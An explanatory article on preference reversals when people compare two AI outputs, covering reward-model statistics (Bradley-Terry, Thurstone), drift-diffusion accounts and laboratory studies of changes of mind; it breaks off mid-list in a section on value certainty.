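# Preference reversals when people compare AI outputs

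## What counts as a reversal when people compare two AI outputs

When a person compares two AI outputs, a preference reversal is a change in which one they prefer. It can happen within a single comparison, as when a listener likes the first answer but then decides the second is better. It can also become apparent only when the person is shown the same pair again days later. Reversals matter to developers because they train the language models behind chatbots on large numbers of such comparisons, and the standard method treats each recorded choice as evidence of a stable preference.

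### From a comparison to a reward model

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt (the question or instruction a user gives the system) and says which is better. The outputs may be text, speech, images or video, and the answer formats also vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Some early projects used eight points, which left no middle option, so the rater had to take a side. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), raters placed each response on its own slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"), with the numbers hidden, and then pressed A, Tie or B.

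Before training, developers usually reduce the answer to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strong the preference was. Lambert recounts that Meta used the strength of preference for Llama 2, requiring a larger difference in score between two outputs when raters had seen a larger difference in quality, but dropped this for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

Developers use the labels from human comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. Developers then use these scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. Training a model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

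Getting from choices to scores takes a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. During training, the software adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen output scores 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

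If a rater compares the same pair twice and independently chooses A with probability $p$ each time, the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Score difference | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Bradley-Terry allows raters to choose differently when they repeat a comparison, because it assumes that the scores are fixed and the choices vary randomly around them. Lambert sees a problem with this assumption, since reinforcement learning treats rewards as fixed but human preferences drift, possibly even while a rater labels many examples in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that preferences must never run in a circle, that a single number must capture everything that matters, and that it must make no difference who the rater is. According to *From RLHF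 to Direct Alignment* (2026), circles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A for brevity.

The condition about who the rater is matters because the same set of labels can come from raters who change their minds or from raters who disagree with each other. If 73% of the labels for a pair favour A, every rater might choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Raters would contradict themselves on 39% of repeats in the first case and never in the second, but the two datasets look the same when each rater gives only one label. Inter-rater agreement, which measures how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item, cannot distinguish the two cases either. Test-retest reliability can, because it is the correlation between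 one rater's judgements of the same items on two occasions, but most projects never collect judgements on a second occasion. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as treating annotators and contexts as interchangeable, which makes one label per pair seem to be enough.

### Early, late, repeat and induced reversals

A leaning is the option a rater favours at a given moment before the final answer. Full exposure is reached once the rater has read, heard or seen both options to the end at least once. A change of leaning is an early reversal if it happens before full exposure, and a late reversal if it happens between full exposure and the final answer.

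A repeat reversal occurs when the same rater sees the same pair again and chooses differently. An induced reversal occurs when an experimenter leads a rater to change or disown a choice by altering the format, the presentation or the record of that choice. Wu, for instance, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. On one trial in five, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their own choice. Participants reported nothing wrong in 91% of the 200 swaps.

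The log below is invented, but it follows the audio set-up of Broukhim and colleagues, in which raters had to play each clip through once and could then replay it freely. The prompt is a question about how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Both sliders start at 50.

| Time | What happens | Slider A | Slider B | Leaning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Rater starts clip A | 50 | 50 | None | |
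| 0:22 | Clip A ends; rater raises A | 70 | 50 | A | |
| 0:26 | Rater starts clip B | 70 | 50 | A | |
| 0:41 | Clip B still playing; rater raises B above A | 70 | 78 | B | Early reversal |
| 0:52 | Clip B ends (full exposure) | 70 | 78 | B | |
| 0:57 | Rater replays clip A | 70 | 78 | B | |
| 1:12 | Rater catches a warning about hot water, missed the first time, and raises A | 85 | 78 | A | Late reversal |
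| 1:24 | Rater presses A and submits | 85 | 78 | A | |

The training set contains only the prompt, the two outputs and the fact that A won. A rater who preferred A throughout would have left the same label. Keeping the final slider positions would preserve the seven-point gap but not the changes that led to it. Comparing the rater's first leaning with the final answer would also miss both reversals, since the rater began and ended with A.

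The distinction between early and late is also less sharp than it looks in a table. If this rater had waited until 0:53 to move the slider, the same change of mind would have counted as late. The log records when the rater's hand moved, which was some moments after the thought. Timing is even harder to establish with written outputs, because a page of text has no equivalent of a clip ending, so a researcher needs some other trace of reading to tell when the rater had seen the whole output.

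In Broukhim and colleagues' audio trials, raters replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 214 of 920 cases, or 23.3%. A replay is not itself a reversal, because some of those raters may have been confirming what they already thought.

### Why the rates do not compare

A reversal rate is the share of comparisons in which a stated kind of reversal occurs. The kind matters, and the literature uses "preference reversal" in more than one sense. In economics and psychology, the term has an older meaning, a conflict between the answers to two ways of asking for a preference, as when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term in roughly this sense, for people who choose A over B but give B the higher rating.

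Some AI papers use "reversal rate" in another sense. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people pairs of answers, one from an AI system and one from a real user of a question-and-answer or discussion site. They asked which answer looked more human-written and which the reader would rather like or endorse. Their reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the majority choice on one question differed from the majority choice on the other. It ranged from 43.9% to 56.7%, depending on how the AI answers were produced. This kind of reversal doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because a reader can consistently think that one answer sounds more human and the other is better.

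Rates for early, late, repeat and induced reversals cannot be compared directly, because two types can have the same rate for different reasons. One rater might have fixed tastes, always hear A first, give it a decent mark, and turn out to like B more in half of all pairs. Under the log's rule for interpreting the sliders, this rater makes an early reversal in about half of all comparisons but never makes a repeat reversal, since the preferences are stable. Another rater might have no preferences, leave the sliders alone, and press A or B at random after the clips end. This rater has no early or late reversals, but a repeat reversal rate of 50%.

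Task design also affects reversal rates. An interface without a replay button removes one of the main opportunities for a late reversal. If there is a tie button, researchers have to decide whether going from A to a tie counts as a reversal or half of one. Rates can also have different denominators. Wu's 91% is the share of swapped trials in which the swap went unreported, so it doesn't measure how many people came to prefer the other response.

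### Close pairs, unsure raters and judgements that would not be repeated

Closeness, uncertainty and instability are different things, though people who write about noisy preference data often conflate them. A pair is close when the rater thinks neither output is much better than the other. A rater is uncertain when they have little confidence in their judgement. A judgement is unstable when the rater might choose differently on another occasion.

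Strong preference, confidence and consistency often go together, but they don't have to. A rater can be quite certain that two answers are equally good. Someone who knows no chemistry may find one answer about bleach far better than the other and still doubt their judgment. A rater who settles every near-tie by choosing the shorter answer will make the same choice each time, however close the two answers are in quality.

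Rating interfaces mostly capture how close the rater finds the two outputs. When raters in Broukhim and colleagues' study pressed "Tie", their two sliders were less than 4 points apart on average. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, offers "Cannot Judge" as well as "Tie", for cases of missing content, failed playback or too little visual evidence. This separates "equally good" from "impossible to say", but neither button lets a rater who has seen everything and prefers A record that they aren't sure.

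*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes data on whether people repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people and pairs it could easily be chance. The remaining 32% may overstate the reversal rate, because the scale included "about the same" and a move from A to a tie would count as a failure to repeat without being a switch to B. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, because these had been more consistent. In effect, they used reported closeness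 as a stand-in for stability, which is a reasonable filter but an imperfect one, since 12 of the 46 strong preferences were not repeated.

An older rival of Bradley-Terry shows why choices alone cannot separate the two. In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model of 1927, which *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets beside Bradley-Terry, the value of each output is itself a draw from a bell curve, with a mean $u$ and a spread $\sigma$:

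$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rater chooses A 84% of the time if A's mean is 1 higher and the combined spread is 1, and also if A's mean is 3 higher and the combined spread is 3. Steady judgement of a close pair can therefore produce the same choice rates as erratic judgement of a widely separated pair, so we can infer only the ratio of the mean difference to the spread from the labels.

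Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. But they argue that models of this family do not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

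## Why a rater's preference can change during a comparison

A rater's leaning can change because they learn something new, their judgement is noisy, their attention moves to another attribute, they start judging by a different standard, or they had no preference at first and are forming one as they go. Several of these can happen in the same comparison, and only some mean the rater is unsure.

### Five causes

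A rater who has read only one of two answers has to guess how good the other will be. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025) propose that people start by assuming an option is typical and adjust their estimate as they look at it. In their two experiments, consumer items alternated on a screen, one for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200. People chose the longer-shown item more often when both items were good, but less often when both were poor. This makes sense if people treat an item they have barely seen as roughly average, and so underrate good items and overrate poor ones.

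In the researchers' formula, the estimated value of an option is the typical value plus a fraction of the difference between what the person has seen and what is typical. The fraction grows with each look. If one look carries as much information as the initial expectation, the fraction is 1/2 after one look, 3/4 after three and 9/10 after nine. Suppose a typical answer is worth 50 to a rater, A is worth 64 and B is worth 70. Ignoring noise, a rater who has looked at A nine times and B once puts A at 62.6 and B at 60, and so leans towards A. After two more looks at B, the rater puts it at 65 and leans towards B instead, without having made a mistake.

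A rater's judgment of the same reply can also vary between readings because of errors. The rater can misread a sentence, forget an earlier paragraph, or imagine the advice working better than it would. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave the same reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, although it merely repeated the user's prompt. They attributed the 47 to careless reading.

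A shift in attention can change which output a rater prefers, even if the rater has read everything correctly. Suppose A is 3 points better on accuracy and B is 4 points better on tone. A rater who gives accuracy 60% of the weight and tone 40% prefers A by 0.2 points, but would prefer B by 0.5 points if the weights were equal. Dwelling on B's friendly opening for a few seconds could be enough to shift the weights that far. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, a study of choices about money, also treats attention to attributes and options as central to how people accumulate evidence.

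A rater may also change criteria and so answer a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. They describe this as a difference between annotators, but one rater could also switch meanings while reading. One annotator in their data rated the same neutral AI reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the reply looked balanced one time and evasive the other, but the annotator left no explanation.

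The remaining possibility is that the rater had no settled preference to change. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them. In one experiment, at a Las Vegas casino, players chose between a bet with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2/12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

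In another experiment, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally good, then chose between them in a later session. If the options had been equal to them, they should have chosen at random. Instead they tended to take whichever was better on the more important attribute, such as a typist's accuracy rather than speed. Slovic lists other ways in which people build a preference, including ignoring what the options share, dropping differences that seem minor, and bringing in new considerations that favour one side. A rater who does these things in turn could change which output they prefer several times, even if they read both correctly.

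Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals but, according to Slovic, succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People seldom rate AI outputs under such conditions. However, the casino experiment compares two ways of asking, not two moments in one comparison, so we can't use it to estimate how often a rater builds a preference midway through.

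If a rating log shows that someone's sliders favoured B but they then pressed the button for A, they may have weighted the attributes differently for each answer format, without changing their mind in between. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes in which the format made a large difference. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives.

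### A running total that changes sign

Psychologists commonly describe a choice between two options, A and B, with the drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich (2026) compares to a tug-of-war in *The Drift Diffusion Model*. In this model, the decision-maker keeps a running total of the evidence. The total is positive when A is ahead and negative when B is ahead.

1. The total begins at a starting point, which is zero if the person has no initial inclination.
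2. At each moment the person takes in a piece of evidence. Its average value is the drift rate, which is larger when one option is clearly better for them. Individual pieces vary randomly around that average.
3. The person adds the new piece to the total.
4. When the total reaches an upper boundary they choose A, and when it reaches a lower boundary they choose B. Cautious people set the boundaries further apart.

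In symbols, as *Semantic influences on object detection* sets them out, each change in the total $y$ is

$$dy = v\,dt + dn$$

where $v$ is the drift rate, $dt$ is a short interval of time and $dn$ is random noise with an average of zero. The sign of $y$ is the model's counterpart of a leaning. In the following invented example, a rater compares two answers about removing red wine from a wool jumper, and stops when the total reaches 6 or −6.

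| What the rater notices | Evidence for A | Running total | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives clear steps | +3 | +3 | A |
| A is long-winded | −1 | +2 | A |
| B gives exact quantities | −4 | −2 | B |
| B is easy to follow | −1 | −3 | B |
| On rereading, B recommends hot water, which would shrink the jumper | +5 | +2 | A |
| On rereading, A warns against hot water | +4 | +6 | A, and the rater stops |

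The total can also change sign through noise alone. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) illustrates the process with a counter that starts at 10 and ends at 0 or 20. At each step it moves up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one otherwise. The counter reaches 20 in 98% of runs, but it crosses 10 at least once in 66% of runs. Many of these crossings go only one step past 10, which a rater might never notice as a leaning. In 28% of runs, though, the counter falls to 7 or lower and still finishes at 20.

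Ratcliff and McKoon also use an upward probability of 0.55, which corresponds to a closer pair. The counter then reaches the top in 88% of runs, crosses sides in 77%, and recovers from being three steps behind in 39%. Under this model, we would expect raters to change their leaning more often in close pairs, but also fairly often in pairs where they nearly always make the same final choice.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to comparisons of AI responses, with boundaries at $b$ and $-b$. If we ignore how long the rater took, the chance of choosing A is a logistic function of $2bv$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $2bv$ as the difference between the two scores, so a score difference reflects the rater's caution ($b$) as well as their preference ($v$). In the example of the counter, moving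 each boundary from ten steps away to five reduces the chance of finishing at the top from 98% to 88%, even though the evidence is just as favourable. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the researchers propose using response times to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who differ from one another.

The model only loosely fits how people read AI outputs. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, while a rater may spend minutes reading, checking and rereading. Krajbich notes a debate about whether evidence leaks away over time. If it does, what the rater read last would count for more (a recency effect). In the simple version, evidence about both options also arrives throughout the decision, but a rater who reads one output and then the other gets it in two blocks, and a separate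 model is needed for what happens between them.

### Early reversals without any uncertainty

Suppose a rater judges perfectly and knows how good outputs usually are. The qualities of the two outputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. After seeing the first output, the rater leans towards it if it is better than average, and towards the unseen output otherwise. After seeing the second, they choose the better one.

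Each output is equally likely to be above or below average, so there are four equally likely combinations. If one output is above average and the other below, the rater's initial leaning is always right. If both are above average, the rater leans towards the first, and if both are below, towards the second. In both of these cases, the leaning is wrong half the time. Together they make up half of all comparisons, so the reversal rate is 25%.

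A general formula gives the same answer and also covers the late case. When two normal quantities have means of zero and correlation $\rho$, the chance that one is positive and the other negative is

$$P(\text{signs differ}) = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short geometric proof. It represents the two quantities as arrows from a single point, with an angle between them whose cosine is $\rho$. Their signs differ exactly when a random line through that point separates the arrows, which happens with a probability equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees.

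Here $X_1 - m$ determines the rater's leaning, and $X_1 - X_2$ determines the final choice. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the angle between them is 45 degrees and the reversal rate is $\arccos(1/\sqrt{2})/\pi = 25\%$.

The preference gap is the size of $X_1 - X_2$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. To find its average in each group of trials, we can use a result that Li (2018), in *Sign-Full Random Projections*, derived for compressing data. For standard normal quantities, the average size of one of them, counting only the cases in which the signs differ and zero otherwise, is $(1-\rho)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Where the signs agree, it is $(1+\rho)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}\,s$ and dividing by the share of trials in each group gives

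$$\text{reversed: } \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s\,(1-\rho)/\sqrt{2\pi}}{0.25} \approx 0.66s \qquad \text{not reversed: } \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s\,(1+\rho)/\sqrt{2\pi}}{0.75} \approx 1.28s$$

Pairs with an early reversal are about half as far apart as the rest, because early reversals happen only when both outputs are on the same side of average, and such outputs tend to be close together. Doubt is not the cause, since the rater in this model has none after seeing both outputs.

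These results depend on the rater's using the average as the standard. Frömer and colleagues' experiments broadly support this, although in one of them people seemed to expect items to be somewhat worse than they were. A rater with low expectations leans towards the first output too often. If a share $p$ of outputs falls below the rater's standard, the early reversal rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} - p(1-p)$$

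The reversal rate is lowest, at 25%, when $p$ is one half. If sliders start at 50 and a rater scores 90% of first outputs above that, the rate is 41%. A rater who always leans towards the first output reverses half the time. For that rater, the mean gap is 1.13$s$ whether or not the preference reverses, so an early reversal is no longer a sign that the pair is close.

The quality of the two outputs may also be correlated, because both may be good when the prompt is easy and bad when it is hard. If the correlation is 0.5 and the rater's standard is the average across all prompts, the early reversal rate rises to 33%. An observed rate well above 25% therefore doesn't indicate unreliable judgement.

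### Late reversals from two noisy looks

In the early model, the rater has all the information they need by the time of full exposure, and their preference never changes after that. The simplest way to explain a late reversal is to add noise to the model.

Suppose the rater looks at the whole pair twice and favours the output that seems better each time. Each look gives the true preference gap plus an error, and the errors are independent and equally large on average. The reliability $r$ is the correlation between the two looks, or equivalently the share of their variation that comes from real differences between outputs. By the same formula as before, the rater favours different outputs on the two looks with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. At $r = 0.8$ the angle is 36.9 degrees out of 180, so the late reversal rate is 20.5%.

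The mean gap takes one more step, because the interesting gap is the true one and the rater sees it only through noise. For a pair with a given true gap, let $q$ be the chance that one look has the right sign. Two looks then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, as in any repeated comparison. Averaging the gap over all pairs, weighted by this probability, and then dividing by the reversal rate gives

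$$\text{mean true gap in reversed trials} = \frac{\dfrac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(1-\dfrac{4\sqrt{r}}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{r}\right)}{\arccos(r)/\pi}$$

At $r = 0.8$ the numerator is 0.095$s$, and the mean for trials with a reversal is 0.47$s$. The mean over all trials is 1.13$s$, so the mean for trials without a reversal is 1.30$s$.

| Reliability of one look | Late reversal rate | Mean true gap, reversed | Mean true gap, not reversed |
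|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.75$s$ | 1.32$s$ |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.57$s$ | 1.32$s$ |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.47$s$ | 1.30$s$ |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.33$s$ | 1.26$s$ |

A researcher would see the gap between the rater's sliders after the second look, which includes the error. At $r = 0.8$, Li's formula gives a gap of 0.62$s$ in reversed trials and 1.43$s$ in the rest.

At a reliability of about 0.7, late reversals are as common as early ones and the gaps are similar (0.57$s$ against 0.66$s$). The reversal rate and a measure of closeness are therefore not enough to distinguish a rater who is learning about the second output from one whose judgement wavers. Timing helps, because only a rater whose judgement wavers can reverse after full exposure to both outputs. If the models are roughly right, an early reversal is evidence of a closer pair but does not require uncertainty, whereas a late reversal requires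 noise, reconsideration or a detail the rater missed.

### Memory, rereading and corrected errors

The late model assumes that a rater's errors on the first and second looks are independent. But raters remember what they thought a minute earlier, including what they got wrong, so a low rate of late reversals can come from repeating the same mistakes. Suppose the rater's reliability is 0.8 and half of the error variance in the first look carries over to the second. The correlation between looks is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the late reversal rate falls from 20.5% to 14.4%. Someone who assumed independent errors would conclude that the rater's reliability was 0.9.

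A rater who remembers earlier looks may also combine them with later ones, as in the drift-diffusion model. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of research on confidence, explains that combining repeated samples raises the signal relative to the noise. If the rater averages two equally reliable looks, the second changes the leaning only if it disagrees with the first and is stronger, which halves the reversal rate to 10.2%.

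Rereading may also add information. In the jumper example, the rater finds the advice about hot water only on the second reading, and their new leaning is better founded than the old one. In the extreme case where the second reading is free of error, the rater changes their leaning in 14.8% of trials, and every change corrects a mistake.

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives a formula that extends the calculation of signs to three correlated quantities. We can use it to calculate how often a late reversal corrects an error, meaning that the rater switches to the output with the higher true value for them. The first look has a reliability of 0.8 in each row.

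| How the rater reaches the final answer | Late reversal rate | Reversals that correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the second look, which is equally noisy | 20.5% | 50% |
| Averages the two looks | 10.2% | 69% |
| Uses only the second look, which has no error | 14.8% | 100% |

The averaging rater's final answer is right in 89% of trials, compared with 85% for the first look alone. Discarding every comparison with a late reversal would therefore remove some of the labels that the rater had corrected. A late reversal is evidence that the first look was unreliable, but whether the final answer is better depends on why the rater changed.

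All three rows apply only if each pair has a true gap that the rater can judge rightly or wrongly. If Slovic's account applies, the gap may change while the rater decides, and "correcting an error" loses its meaning. A third look could distinguish some of these explanations. If the looks are independent and equally noisy, a rater who favoured A and then B is equally likely to favour either on the third. A rater who switched after noticing a missed detail should stay with B, as should one who formed a preference for B while deciding and kept it. The third look would have to be fresh, however, because a rater who remembers just choosing B may choose it again for that reason alone.

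## Laboratory studies of people changing their minds between two options

Psychologists have mostly studied changes of mind with simple visual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. These tasks have a right answer, so researchers can tell whether a change of mind corrected a mistake or caused one. Researchers can't check a preference between two AI outputs this way.

### Reversals in the first half-second

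In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (2009), Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues had three people watch a patch of dots, some of which drifted left or right together while the rest jumped at random. Participants moved a handle to the left or right target to show which way they thought the dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so no new evidence could appear during the movement. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it started towards one and finished at the other.

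Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and they made all three participants more accurate. People most often corrected a wrong first choice when the motion was moderately strong. Weak motion gave them little reason to reconsider, and they rarely made mistakes when the motion was very strong.

The researchers proposed that people could improve on their first choice with nothing more to look at because seeing the dots and starting the hand movement together take 300 to 400 milliseconds. The last part of the display therefore came too late to affect the first choice, but could still lead people to change it. The researchers tested this using random fluctuations in the dots, which briefly favoured one direction or the other. Early fluctuations tended to support the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little relation to it. On trials with a reversal, however,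 the late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice.

In terms of the drift-diffusion model, the running total of evidence keeps moving after it reaches a boundary and triggers a response. The researchers' estimates imply that participants changed course only once the total had passed zero and gone between 48% and 96% of the way to the opposite boundary, depending on the person. Someone could therefore come to lean slightly towards the other option without showing it.

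Effort may explain some of this reluctance. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) varied the distance between the targets. With the targets close together, their four participants changed their minds on 1–5% of trials. Moving the targets apart reduced reversals for three of the four, by as much as 90%, although first choices stayed about as fast and accurate. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that changing the answer took too much effort. Speed matters too, since two of Resulaj and colleagues' participants changed their minds less often when asked to respond more slowly.

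These are late reversals by the definition used for AI outputs, because participants had already seen all the evidence. But their cause is closer to that of an early reversal, since participants were still processing the last of that evidence.

### Changing an answer without losing confidence

Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, used a similar task with four targets, each combining a choice of left or right with high or low confidence. Participants gave both answers in one movement and could change either on the way. They earned points for correct choices, and the scoring made it worth reporting high confidence only if they thought they had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

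The table shows how often each participant changed direction and what happened to their confidence when they did. Each figure is a percentage of that participant's trials, and each participant completed between 5,000 and about 9,000.

| Participant | Changed direction | Confidence unchanged | Confidence fell | Confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.57% | 1.03% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.31% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
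| 3 | 0.7% | 0.49% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 2.40% | 1.36% | 0.26% |

Reported confidence did not change in 60% to 77% of reversals. When it did change, it fell three to nine times as often as it rose. This is weaker evidence of doubt than it looks, because people started with high confidence on most trials, so they had more chances to lower it than to raise it. On the other hand, a scale with only two levels would miss a small drop.

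For three of the four participants, reversals corrected a wrong choice more often than they changed a right one to a wrong one. The result for participant 3 was less clear (p = 0.084). All four changed only their confidence more often than they changed their choice. A rating log that records only which output the rater prefers would miss these changes in confidence.

The researchers attribute both kinds of change to the same late-arriving evidence. Recordings made inside the brains of people with epilepsy provide some support for this. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* reports that the areas linked to gathering evidence, to confidence and to changes of mind overlap.

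### Reversals after the evidence has been processed

In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the effect of processing delays. Eleven people watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds and were told to wait until the dots had gone before moving a mouse cursor to their answer. They changed their minds on 3% of trials, with individual rates from 0.3% to 6.1%. Of these changes, 72% came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared, probably too late for unprocessed evidence to be the cause.

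Final answers were less accurate on trials with a reversal than on trials without one. But when the motion was moderately clear, people who changed their minds ended up right more than half the time. Because there were only two possible answers, these reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. Suppose people are right on 85 of every 100 trials when they keep their first choice, and on 60 of every 100 when they reverse it. If they had kept their first choice on the reversal trials, they would have been right on only 40 of every 100.

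Atiya and colleagues found that reversals were more common after a slow first response, whereas earlier studies had linked them to fast ones. They attribute both the slowness and the reversals to uncertainty, which they represent in a simulated network of neurons. But they did not ask participants how sure they were, so the role of uncertainty is inferred from the model.

### A second look, free or fixed

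Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, did ask about confidence, and their task is more like rereading two answers. In the first experiment, 28 people saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, said which had more dots, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to switch freely between the patches before choosing and rating their confidence again. Because they had seen both patches before the first choice, every change of mind was a late reversal.

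People were more likely to change their minds if their first choice was wrong or they had been unsure of it. They were less confident in their second choice when it differed from the first, even though second choices were more accurate overall.

During the four seconds, people spent more time looking at the patch they had already chosen, especially if they were confident. The greater the share of time they spent on it, the less likely they were to change their minds. A second experiment, with 18 people, compared this free viewing with a fixed schedule. On a third of the fixed trials, both patches appeared for equal times, and on the rest, one appeared for three times as long as the other. Under the fixed schedule, extra time on the first choice had no detectable effect on whether people kept it.

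Kaanders and colleagues conclude that evidence has more influence when people choose to look at it. But people who still favour their first choice may look at it more, in which case the looking reflects their preference rather than causing it. The researchers argue against this by saying that viewing time was related to confidence in the second choice only in the first experiment, but their results show a positive relationship in both experiments. The first choice also stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes back to it.

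Overall, people changed their minds about equally often whether or not they were free to choose what to look at. Imposed viewing time can still affect choices, as it did in Frömer and colleagues' experiments with consumer items.

These findings show that doubt and reversals go together, but not that one causes the other. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, researchers altered the evidence so that 28 people became slightly more confident but no more accurate or faster. People whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). This suggests that doubt helps to cause reversals, although people who respond strongly to the altered evidence may differ from the rest in other ways too.

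People can change their minds while unsure and still stick with the new choice. In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* (2022), Rouault, Weiss and colleagues had 33 people judge sequences of tilted bars while a hidden rule changed without warning. In one condition, participants only watched the bars and reported which of two sources they came from, and in the other, they chose which source to draw from.

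With this control, participants switched less often (on 22% of trials, against 32%) and were less confident when they did, but they were more likely to stick with the new choice on the next decision. New evidence kept arriving and the right answer changed, so these weren't late reversals about a fixed pair. Still, they show that low confidence after a switch doesn't necessarily mean the person will soon switch back.

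### Choices with no right answer

Much of what psychologists know about confidence comes from perceptual tasks. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* suggests that this is because experimenters can fully control the evidence in those tasks. When people choose between two snacks, experimenters control the pictures but not the memories and appetites people bring, and they have no correct answers to check choices against. So they usually ask people to rate each snack separately and then choose between snacks. A choice is consistent if the person takes the snack they rated higher.

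Consistency between ratings and choices is an imperfect substitute for accuracy because the ratings are noisy too. Suppose a person has stable tastes, and their ratings and choices each favour the snack they really like better 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two will agree in only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. An inconsistent choice could come from a careless rating, a careless choice or a real change in taste. So researchers can say a reversal towards the higher-rated snack corrected an error only if they assume the rating was right.

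Consistency, like accuracy, improves when the options are further apart in rating. Lee (2025), in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, had people rate 300 snacks and then choose among them three at a time. When the two best-rated snacks were less than about 11 points apart on a 100-point scale, people chose the higher-rated one 54% of the time. This rose to 74% and then 84% as the gap widened to between 22 and 33 points. Average confidence rose from 62% to 74% over the same range.

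In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) asked people how certain they were of each rating they gave. In the first study, people rated every snack three times, and their ratings varied less for snacks they felt more certain about. The correlation was modest (−0.245), so certainty only roughly predicted whether people would give the same rating again.

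In their second study, another group rated snacks and then chose between pairs. The researchers tested whether certainty about the ratings affected three things:

- **Consistency:** According to the average coefficients in their model, a snack rated 10 points higher would win 77% of the time when certainty was high and 68% when it was low. This difference could be chance (p = 0.108).
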